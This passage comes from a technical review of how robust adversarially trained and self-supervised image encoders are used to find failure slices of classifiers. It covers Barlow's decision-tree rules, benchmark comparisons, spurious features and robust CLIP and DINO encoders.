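Here E is the average over images x and their labels y, and ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two problems. It first takes a few gradient steps to find a harmful perturbation for each image, shrinking the perturbation whenever its size exceeds ρ. It then updates the network's weights using the altered images and their original labels.

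Barlow's encoder is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with ρ = 3. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 3 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.008, or 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation of the same size could instead turn three black pixels white.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial training as a way to make networks more like human vision. Small adversarial changes to an image don't affect what people see in it, so a network that is also unaffected by them should rely on features closer to the ones people use.

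### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give an account of what ordinary networks rely on instead. For two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

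E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose huskies have the label +1 and malamutes −1. A feature that measures face shape has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and a small perturbation can lower that by at most 0.2. Its worst-case correlation is still positive, at 0.4, so the feature is robust. A feature that measures a faint texture has a correlation of 0.5, but a small perturbation can lower that by 0.9, to −0.4, so the feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss. Adversarial training discourages the network from using the texture, because an attacker could turn it into evidence for the wrong breed.

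To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical data and describes these features as noise-like patterns that people generally cannot recognise.

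Because non-robust features are useful, giving them up lowers accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 ImageNet photographs to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one trained at ρ = 3. The ordinary network classified 76.2% of the photographs correctly and the robust one 62.8%. The ordinary network was right on 8,463 photographs that the robust one got wrong, and the reverse was true for 1,807.

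Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features cause the ordinary network's errors in cases like the 1,807, even though nobody has altered the images. In a comparison with a more mildly robust network, filtering out fine detail corrected 32% of these errors. Part of that recovery may occur because many of the photographs lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any change to the image can flip the prediction. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this set and added a similar number of new ones.

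Other researchers have disputed how real non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, then trained several kinds of network on each. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same kind of network reached with the original images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

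| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive, without labels | 78% | 7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training and contain little general information about an image. If so, an encoder that ignores them loses little information useful for describing a slice, though it may miss the cause of an ordinary classifier's error.

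The original theory also leaves some adversarial examples unexplained, and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for causes other than non-robust features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish perturbations that add predictive patterns from "bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained network. They made perturbations that did not transfer to other networks trained in the same way. After slight random changes such as flips, rotations and shifts in colour, 86% of these images went back to their correct category, while 95% of images with ordinary perturbations stayed in the wrong one.

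Crawford and colleagues also found that selecting robust features is harder than it first seemed. A network trained normally on a "robust" set of images classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features left in the set. Barlow avoids this problem because its encoder was itself adversarially trained.

Another explanation is that adversarial examples come from superposition, the overlap between features that occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can shift one feature by making small changes to all the features that overlap with it. In very small networks, changing the overlap changed the robustness and vice versa. In a ResNet-18, the experiments showed only that adversarial training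 reduces overlap.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects the two accounts and argues that adversarial training drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. This would help Barlow, because a rule about a single number is easier to interpret when that number represents only one thing.

### Making a feature visible

To see what a feature responds to, a program can start from an image x₀ and change it step by step to maximise the feature's value,

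max_δ g_i(x₀ + δ),

where g_i is the *i*-th number in the penultimate layer. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on ordinary and robust networks. With an ordinary network, the feature's value rose easily, but the image often looked much as it had at the start or gained patterns that meant nothing to a person. With a robust network, recognisable things appeared, such as stripes or red limbs. The same feature produced the same thing from different starting images, including random noise, and it was also present in the real photographs that activated the feature most.

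A simplified feature, g(x) = w · x, shows where the difference comes from. A perturbation of size ρ can raise this feature by at most ρ‖w‖. Suppose that adding a real buckle to a photograph raises it by 1. If ‖w‖ is 2, an invisible perturbation of size 0.5 can have the same effect. If ‖w‖ is 0.05, the perturbation must be of size 20, nearly seven times the limit used to train Barlow's encoder. Adversarial training favours small values of ‖w‖ because otherwise an invisible change could raise the feature as much as a real buckle does.

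This explains the size of the change but not why it resembles a buckle. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for the resemblance in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Training for robustness discourages sensitivity to changes in every direction, but the network must still tell real images of different categories apart, so it stays sensitive mostly to the ways in which real images differ. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, a network's gradients follow natural variation to exactly the degree that the network ignores noise unrelated to that variation. Their experiments also showed that too much robustness makes the gradients less recognisable, so the most robust encoder available isn't necessarily the best one for Barlow.

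The evidence for early claims that robust networks are closer to human vision was mostly pictures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), for example, points to gradients that follow the edges of objects. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that nobody had yet studied the connection between robust models and human cognition in depth.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, have since tested the claim on 60 people. They generated 1,008 images, each of which a pair of robust classifiers placed in different categories, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", and asked people to choose between the two. The four classifiers agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

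The design makes the average close to 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair can match a person's choice. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore place category boundaries differently from people, but people could still recognise their individual features, which is all Barlow requires.

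### How Barlow turns features into slices

Singla and colleagues analyse one category at a time, grouping images either by their true label or by the classifier's prediction. For the category "purse", grouping by label collects all the images labelled "purse", and the errors are purses that the classifier missed. Grouping by prediction collects all the images that the classifier called a purse, and the errors are other objects that it mistook for one.

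The robust encoder turns each image in the group into 2,048 features. Barlow keeps the 20 with the highest mutual information with the errors, meaning those that most reduce the uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong. It then fits a decision tree to predict the errors. Each split divides the images by whether one feature is above or below a threshold. The tree has at most three levels of splits, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind. The final branches are the candidate slices.

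Singla and colleagues rank the branches by importance, which is error rate multiplied by error coverage. A branch's error coverage is its share of the group's errors. The product prevents two kinds of useless answer. A branch containing only one misclassified image has an error rate of 100% but almost no coverage, and a branch containing the whole group has full coverage but only the average error rate. Barlow reports branches whose coverage exceeds a minimum and whose error rate is far enough above the average. In their automated tests, Singla and colleagues required coverage above 20% and an error rate at least ten percentage points above the average.

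In the purse example, the classifier being tested is an ordinary ResNet-50, which misses 30.9% of the purses. A tree with a single split divides the purses at a value of 0.364 on feature 1456. The counts below follow from the published rates if the category has 1,300 images.

| Branch | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature below 0.364 | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% | 0.268 |
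| Feature at or above 0.364 | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% | 0.076 |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% | 0.309 |

To find out what feature 1456 represents, a person looks at three versions of the six images with the highest values of the feature. The first version is the plain photographs. The second adds a heatmap showing which regions raised the feature. This is possible because each penultimate feature in a ResNet-50 is the average of a grid of values, one for each region of the image. The third version, a "feature attack", amplifies the feature by the method of Engstrom and colleagues. It can clarify what the feature represents when the heatmaps are ambiguous. For one feature, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third, while amplification exaggerated the limbs and tail.

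The heatmaps and the amplified images both suggested that feature 1456 represents buckles. Singla and colleagues then found no buckles in a random selection of errors from the low branch. They call this an overemphasised feature because a buckle is a legitimate sign of a purse, but the classifier relies on it too much. Other failures involve a spurious correlation, where the feature isn't part of the object. When the same classifier labelled a dog a Rhodesian ridgeback, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% when the feature for a dog collar was low.

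The gap in error rate between the two purse branches is about eight times its standard error, too large to be an artifact of searching through many features. But the slice is broad. The low branch contains 47% of all purses, and the classifier gets most of those right. Knowing which branch a purse belongs to removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about whether the classifier will miss it. Some of the other rules isolate errors much better. For hogs, a feature that appeared to represent a pinkish animal was low in about 38% of the images, and those images contained 78% of the errors.

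Like captions chosen with CLIP, these rules are only hypotheses about the cause, since purses without buckles may also be softer or more crowded by other objects. A developer could check by adding buckles to photographs or removing them, then running the classifier again. Singla and colleagues also searched ImageNet's training images, because each category has about 1,300 of them and only 50 validation images. The classifier may have memorised some of the training images, which would hide some failures.

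Barlow can also miss a spurious feature that hasn't yet caused errors. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that recognises an object by its background and is right every time, because the background is always there. Later work therefore examined features whether or not they had caused errors. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), people inspected 5,000 pairs, each consisting of an ImageNet category and a robust feature important for it. The pairs covered all 1,000 categories, and people judged 630 of them, in 357 categories, to be spurious.

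### Do people understand the features?

Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 feature visualisations to 312 crowd workers, and nearly all received five judgements. The features came from 120 groups of images, chosen to include categories with high, medium and low error rates. More than 800 features had average ratings above 3 for both ease of description and confidence.

When asked which view helped most, workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the amplified images in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%. They chose the amplified images, the view that depends most on a robust network, either alone or with the heatmaps in half the answers. Heatmaps can also be produced for an ordinary ResNet-50.

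Workers who found a feature easy to describe did not always agree on what it was. Singla and colleagues list a feature linked to scuba divers among the easy examples, but its five descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". A high ease rating is therefore weak evidence that people have understood a feature correctly.

The second study was closer to real debugging. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour examining failures of a robust ResNet-50 in two groups of images. All of them could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could do so in both. The other four either found features that combined two things, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how an image's appearance related to the feature's value. The first group was deliberately easy. Crowd workers had already rated its main features as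 simple to describe, so ten out of fourteen may overstate how often practitioners can describe a robust model's features.

Participants recognised several surprising dependencies, including a hair feature that affected seat belt detection. Their most common proposal was to collect more data. The study did not check whether their proposals reduced the errors.

Neither study gave participants features from CLIP or an ordinary network for comparison. Singla and colleagues compared visualisations from robust and ordinary networks for five categories and judged the robust ones much easier to interpret, but they left testing this with human participants to future research.

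*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports human studies on debugging, with robust networks used for the visualisations in the main experiments. The studies compared an ordinary final layer, which combines all 2,048 features, with a sparse one that uses only 20 to 30 per category. Participants saw five of the features used for an unnamed category and guessed which of three images the network would match to it best. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, while chance would give 33%. Both layers used the same robust features, so recognisable features were not enough when the network's answer depended on thousands of them. This supports Barlow's restriction to a few features, but it doesn't show whether robust features are better than non-robust ones.

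*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) directly compares how well people can interpret 84 units, or individual features, from each of nine networks, including an ordinary ResNet-50, a robust one and one trained with CLIP's method. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the example images were synthetic, made by amplifying the unit, participants did significantly better on the robust network than on the ordinary one. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, far more often than with synthetic images, even for the robust network.

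So robustness helps mostly with amplified images, and a person may learn more from the photographs that activate a feature most. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict the activations of units from many layers, so the results may not fully carry over to penultimate features or to finding errors. No one appears to have compared how well people debug a classifier with robust features and with ordinary ones.

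Their harder tests raise a problem for Barlow's thresholds. When the two new photographs activated a unit slightly less extremely, people did much worse with real examples and close to chance with synthetic ones. These tests covered the ordinary ResNet-50 and its CLIP version but not the robust network. If robust features behave similarly, a developer may not be able to tell from six photographs with prominent buckles what separates purses just below 0.364 from those just above it. Photographs from both sides of the threshold would better show what the slice contains.

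## Do robust encoders find the failures of ordinary classifiers?

People can often recognise the features in Barlow's rules, but a rule is useful only if it also isolates images that the classifier gets wrong. Plumb and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks with planted slices. PlaneSpot, which searches the classifier's own features, had the highest discovery rate on all three benchmarks, and Barlow had the lowest.

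| Benchmark | Barlow | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|
| SpotCheck (artificial images) | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| COCO (photographs) | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| OpenImages (birds) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Each gap is at least three times its uncertainty. Barlow's false discovery rate on SpotCheck was 0.03, close to PlaneSpot's 0.02, but this is less impressive given how low Barlow's discovery rate was.

### The encoder or the decision tree?

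Barlow differs from the other methods in both its encoder and its search method, and the search method lowered its scores. On the 20 networks used for tuning, its discovery rate was 0.07 with three levels of splits, the most that Singla and colleagues allow, and 0.48 with eleven. Plumb and colleagues therefore used eleven levels in the benchmark.

Shallow trees fail on SpotCheck because each slice is a combination of five to seven values, and a branch with three splits can impose only three conditions. If a branch leaves out even one of the slice's conditions, about half of its images will come from outside the slice, and SpotCheck requires 80% to come from inside. A deeper tree can impose more conditions, but a rule with eleven conditions is no longer easy to understand, and ease of understanding was the main reason for using Barlow.

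Barlow's trees also split on one feature at a time. Suppose snow scenes are the images for which two features add up to more than 1. A single slanted boundary would separate them, but a tree needs many splits to approximate that boundary. Plumb and colleagues found that, of the images in the slices Barlow missed, 44% were in groups with too many images from outside any planted slice and 39% were in groups that merged several slices. Barlow was the only method for which outside images were a more common problem than merged slices, and Plumb and colleagues concluded that such trees are not a promising way to search.

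The encoder may also have contributed, because it was trained on ImageNet's photographs and may represent artificial shapes poorly. But unfamiliar images can't be the main explanation, because Barlow did worst on COCO, which consists of ordinary photographs. Spotlight scored only 0.14 there with the classifier's own features, so a very low score on COCO doesn't necessarily mean the embedding is bad.

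A fair test of robust features would be to use them in another method's clustering step. Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP in Domino with the classifier's own features, but they did not try a robust encoder. Singla and colleagues used robust features in all their trees, so their results don't separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of the search method.

Two of Barlow's published slices provide limited evidence of what robust features might add. Plumb and colleagues looked for both in two-dimensional maps of an ordinary ImageNet classifier's own features. The map for hogs clearly showed the first slice, hogs that are not pink. The map for tiger cats did not show the second, tiger cats without a close-up of the face, on which Barlow had found an error rate of 87.5%, compared with 49.7% for all tiger cats. It instead showed a failure on grey tiger cats indoors. The full set of features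 may still contain the missing distinction, since reducing them to two dimensions discards a lot of information.

### Explaining one network with another's features

Singla and colleagues used the same robust encoder to examine the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. The table gives the share of ImageNet's 1,000 categories in which the tree's most important branch met their thresholds of 20% error coverage and a ten-percentage-point increase in error rate.

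| Classifier examined | Images grouped by | One level of splits | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | True label | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary | True label | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| Robust | Prediction | 78.7% | 80.4% |
| Ordinary | Prediction | 21.1% | 64.9% |

With a single split, the method worked much better on the robust classifier, possibly because features best explain the network they come from. A robust classifier's scores are weighted sums of its features, so a low value of an important feature directly lowers the score. An ordinary classifier computes its scores from different features, so a robust feature can predict that classifier's errors only if it happens to track something that affects them.

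Another possible reason is that the robust classifier makes more errors, which makes the ten-point requirement easier to meet. It missed 72.8% of purses, for example, while the ordinary one missed 30.9%. When a category's error rate is higher, a branch can contain the same share of the errors and still meet the requirement with a larger share of the images. Suppose a branch contains 60% of a category's errors. If the category's error rate is 40%, the branch needs an error rate above 50%, so it must contain less than 48% of the images. If the category's error rate is 5%, the branch needs an error rate above 15%, so it must contain less than 20%.

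To test whether the robust classifier scored higher only because it made more errors, Singla and colleagues compared categories with similar error rates. They scored each tree by adding up the importance of its branches and subtracting the category's overall error rate. The robust classifier still scored higher, so its additional errors can't be the whole explanation. Their published examples, which were selected rather than randomly sampled, show the same pattern. For true-label groups with error rates between 33% and 39%, the robust classifier's scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, while three of the ordinary classifier's four scores were about 0.10 or lower.

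The difference disappeared for label groups when the trees had three levels. This suggests that robust features can describe many failures of an ordinary classifier, but the description often needs more than one feature. The 90% figure is probably too high, because Singla and colleagues fitted and scored each tree on the same images, so deeper trees could score higher by fitting accidental patterns. They also didn't test whether a person could recognise what the images in a branch had in common.

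The two classifiers sometimes failed for different reasons. The most important feature for missed purses was a buckle for the ordinary classifier and strings for the robust one. For tiger cats, it was a close-up face for the ordinary classifier and a green background for the robust one. A developer should therefore fit the rules to the errors of the classifier under test, as Barlow does, rather than assume that a robust classifier fails for the same reasons.

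### Searching combinations of features

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, provide more direct evidence that some failures carry over. They looked for features that can make a classifier predict an object that is absent. For example, several networks label a bird feeder "hummingbird" with no bird in the picture. In ImageNet's training set, these feeders appear only in pictures labelled "hummingbird", so relying on them causes no errors there, and a search through errors on similar images would miss the problem.

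Neuhaus and colleagues look for combinations of features that vary within a category, rather than examining features one at a time. For an image x, they multiply each of the robust network's penultimate features φ(x) by its weight in the final layer for category *k*. The entries of the resulting vector, ψ_k(x), add up to the category's score, apart from a constant.

They then apply principal component analysis to the vectors for the category's training images. This finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, starting with the one along which the vectors vary most. With ψ̄_k as the category's average vector, component *l* contributes

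α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × [v_l · (ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k)]

to the score. Adding up the contributions gives the difference between the image's score and the category's average score.

Suppose there are only two features, and their weighted values for a photograph are 3 and 1 above average. The photograph's score is then 4 above average. If the first direction is (0.8, 0.6), its entries sum to 1.4 and the product in square brackets is 3, so it contributes 1.4 × 3, or 4.2. The second direction, (−0.6, 0.8), contributes 0.2 × −1, or −0.2. The two contributions add up to 4. If the first component responds to bird feeders, the feeder is the main reason for the high score.

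To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey image and changed it to increase α_l. This step requires a robust network, as Barlow's amplified images do. For each category, they did this for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the category most confidently.

A person inspected each of the ten images, along with heatmaps and the five training photographs with the highest values of α_l. The person marked a component as misleading if the generated image and the photographs consistently showed something other than the category's object, and the heatmaps highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 misleading components remained, in 233 categories.

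The comparison with earlier work supports searching combinations of features. *Salient ImageNet* examined the five most important robust features for each category individually, and reported no misleading feature for 46 of the 100 categories that Neuhaus and colleagues later used for testing. They argue that the most important individual features often pick out similar images, while perpendicular components pick out different ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the two projects used different robust networks and the 100 categories came from Neuhaus and colleagues' own findings. But it suggests that robust features contain information that a search through single features can miss.

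### Do ordinary classifiers share these weaknesses?

For each of the 100 categories, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that contained the misleading feature but not the object. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier distinguished these photographs from real examples of the category. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of a feeder alone. A classifier that ignored feeders should score close to 1.

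| Network | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 0.910 |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP's method | 0.912 |

The misleading features affected networks with very different designs, including some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of 2022 and 2023. But they affected ordinary networks much less than the robust one, and training on more data reduced the effect further.

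The scores don't measure what share of a robust network's weaknesses also affect ordinary networks. Neuhaus and colleagues tested only 100 of the 322 components. They also used four networks, three of them ordinary, to select the photographs, and included a photograph only if at least two of the four wrongly assigned it to the category. Every photograph had therefore been misclassified by at least one ordinary network. This selection is reasonable for building a difficult test, but it overstates how often such features cause errors in ordinary classifiers.

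A repair tested by Neuhaus and colleagues also suggests that ordinary networks encode some of the same misleading features as the robust network. Removing the misleading components' positive contributions from the robust network's scores raised its AUC from 0.630 to 0.763. For each of the other networks, they found the direction in its own weighted features that varied most closely with each misleading component, then removed that direction's contribution in the same way. The AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.860 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 0.748 to 0.795 for a larger ResNet-101. These gains are small either because the ordinary networks rely less on the misleading features or because one matching direction captures each feature imperfectly.

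*From What to How* (2025) used 50 of the misleading features to test CLIP models. The features misled the CLIP models less than they misled linear classifiers, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A list of weaknesses found with a robust network can therefore help test newer models, but some of the weaknesses may no longer apply.

*Spuriosity Rankings* tested transfer on a wider range of models without selecting images that had fooled them. In each of 357 ImageNet categories, it ranked the validation images by how strongly they activated the robust features that people had judged spurious. It then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images. On average, each of the 89 models was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, which lacked the usual cues. The same categories tended to have large gaps across models, with an average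 correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

This is good evidence that robust features can rank images in a way that predicts ordinary classifiers' errors. It is weaker evidence about what causes those errors, because an otter photographed away from water may also be smaller or in an unusual pose, which could make the image harder for every model. In 15.7% of the categories, accuracy was lower when the cue was present. Models were 54.2 points less accurate on pictures of car wheels that strongly showed the usual cue, the body of a car, because "car" categories compete with "car wheel". A developer should therefore examine images at both ends of a feature's range.

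A developer can use a robust encoder that was trained on other images. *Spuriosity Rankings* used features from a robust ImageNet network on Waterbirds and CelebA, training only a new final layer. On Waterbirds, some features responded entirely to the backgrounds, and the images with the lowest values for those features included waterbirds on land. On CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour, some features responded to faces and skin colour. These examples suggest that a robust encoder can reveal slices in new datasets, though *Spuriosity Rankings* didn't report a discovery rate for either dataset.

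### What robust training costs

The robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues used classified 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Low accuracy matters less for an encoder than for a classifier in use, because Barlow already has each image's true label and uses it to group the images. But the low accuracy suggests that the encoder misses some of the differences between similar objects, and a slice may depend on one of those differences.

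Robust networks also tend to rely more on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 robust networks in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Half were trained against L2 perturbations, as Barlow's encoder was, and half against L∞ perturbations, which limit the change to any single colour value. In one test, they placed objects on backgrounds from the same category or on random backgrounds. With random backgrounds, accuracy fell by 9.7% of its original value for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained against strong L2 perturbations. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones.

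A linear model shows why the type of perturbation matters. If the model's weights are θ, an attacker with budget ε can shift its score by at most ε times the L2 norm of θ for L2 perturbations, or ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values for L∞ perturbations.

A classifier could give all its weight to the shape of a bird, so that θ = (1, 0), or divide it between the shape and an equally informative background, so that θ = (0.5, 0.5). Dividing the weight reduces the most that an L2 perturbation of size ε can shift the score from ε to about 0.71ε, because the attacker has to spread the perturbation over both features. The largest shift from an L∞ perturbation remains ε. Training against L2 perturbations therefore favors using the background even when the shape would be enough. The drawback is that the two features pull the score in opposite directions when a water-bird stands on land.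 Moayeri and colleagues show that L∞ training can also favor using the background when the background features vary on a larger scale than the object's features.

Their experiments on Waterbirds fit this account. They trained new final layers on the networks' fixed features and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) also found that adversarial training made ResNets less sensitive to the foreground relative to the background, but so did contrastive training, the general approach CLIP uses. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies how adversarial perturbations affect reliance on such cues.

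Sensitivity to backgrounds could help slice discovery. An encoder that represents snow, water and grass may separate slices defined by those surroundings, even if a classifier built on it would make more mistakes. But a developer could mistake the encoder's emphasis on backgrounds for evidence about the classifier under test.

### Robust versions of CLIP

Most of this evidence comes from robust ResNets trained on ImageNet's labels. Newer methods can make an existing CLIP encoder robust while largely preserving its embeddings. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use a method called FARE, which trains a new encoder φ to minimise

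max_δ ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder and δ is any permitted perturbation. The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the unperturbed one. Because the embeddings stay close to the originals, they remain compatible with CLIP's text encoder. The training needs no labels or captions, so Croce and colleagues also used it to make robust versions of DINO.

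The main test measured how often encoders matched people's choices of which of two images was more similar to a third. The images differed in properties such as pose, colour and the number of objects. One CLIP encoder matched people's choices 85.1% of the time before robust training and 91.1% afterwards. For a DINO encoder, the rate rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%. Robust training therefore improved these similarity judgements, although it usually lowers classification accuracy.

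Croce and colleagues also started with a grey image and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. This produced recognisable content with the robust CLIP encoder but noise with the original. A robust CLIP encoder could therefore be used to combine Barlow's visualisations with Domino's captions, and its embeddings could be grouped with Domino's clustering step instead of a decision tree.

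Croce and colleagues applied their encoders to image similarity, retrieval and content filtering, but no one appears to have tried robust CLIP for slice discovery yet. A closer match to human judgments of similarity might make the groups more coherent, but the groups might still not match the classifier's failures. Running Domino with the original and robust versions of the same CLIP encoder would test both the groups' coherence and their match to the failures, and would isolate the effect of robustness much better than the existing comparisons with Barlow.

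## Does it matter which external encoder is used?

CLIP, BiT and Inception learned from captions or category labels, which shaped what they had to distinguish. Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone and might separate failure slices that captions and labels rarely mention.

### How self-supervised encoders learn

The best-known self-supervised encoders are Meta's DINO family. Training takes several random crops of one photograph and rewards the network for giving them matching outputs. It uses two copies of the network, a "student" that sees every crop and a "teacher" that sees only the large ones. Each copy turns a crop into probabilities over thousands of unnamed categories, which the network works out for itself. If the teacher gives category *k* the probability tₖ for one crop and the student gives it sₖ for another, the loss is

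L = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ.

For example, the teacher might receive most of a photograph of a husky in snow and give three categories probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student receives only the husky's head and gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Training adjusts the student to lower the loss, while the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's. Training also adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent the two copies from matching by giving every image the same output.

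To predict the teacher's output from the head alone, the student has to learn which textures, poses and settings tend to occur together. No caption determines which of these matter. But training also changes the crops' colours, blurs some, turns some grey and mirrors about half, so the encoder learns to give less weight to colour and left-right orientation.

DINOv2 (2023) also hides patches of the student's image and trains the student to match the teacher's output for each hidden patch, which encourages it to record what is in each part of the image. DINOv3 (2025) scaled this approach up to a model with seven billion parameters, trained on about 1.7 billion images. Some caption-trained encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 (2025), have added self-supervised objectives, so the two types are becoming less distinct. DINO encoders come without a text encoder, although researchers have since trained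 text encoders to match them.

### What captions leave out

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured whether each feature in CLIP responded more strongly to images or to their captions. Most responded more strongly to captions. Those that responded more strongly to images captured things that are hard to put into words, such as repeating patterns in various shapes and colours. DeCLIP, a variant that adds self-supervision, had a more balanced mix, but it was also trained on different data.

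On some tasks, CLIP and DINO encoders give similar results. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) ranked six tools for adding environmental conditions to images, and CLIP and DINOv3 embeddings gave the same order except for the top two. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) used image similarity to guess which of 12 clusters of training images had most influenced a generated image. The best DINOv2 method was right 18.9% of the time and the best CLIP method 17.8%, even though the clusters had been defined using CLIP. Chance would give about 8%.

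Encoders can also record properties that people can't see, such as the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixels. In a large web collection, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens help to predict the caption. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained encoders with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million images. The more closely camera settings correlated with the subject in a set, the more the type of camera interfered with matching images by content.

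Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet labels and found that changing colours, blurring images and removing colour during training greatly reduced its sensitivity to traces of the camera and compression. DINOv2 is trained with the same changes, and earlier work found it among the least sensitive encoders. CLIP might therefore group photographs by camera or compression, and a person would be unable to see what they share. DINOv2 is less likely to return such a group, but more likely to miss a classifier's real failure on one camera's images.

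### Images that CLIP cannot tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) and DINOv2 does not (below 0.6). The researchers selected 150 pairs and wrote a simple question about each image, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

A language model sorted the differences into nine categories. The researchers then assembled 15 pairs per category and tested whether ten CLIP-type models could match both images in each pair to their captions. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

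| What differs between the images | Original CLIP | Highest score of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position and relation to other things | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 46.7% |
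| Text in the image | 6.7% | 26.7% |
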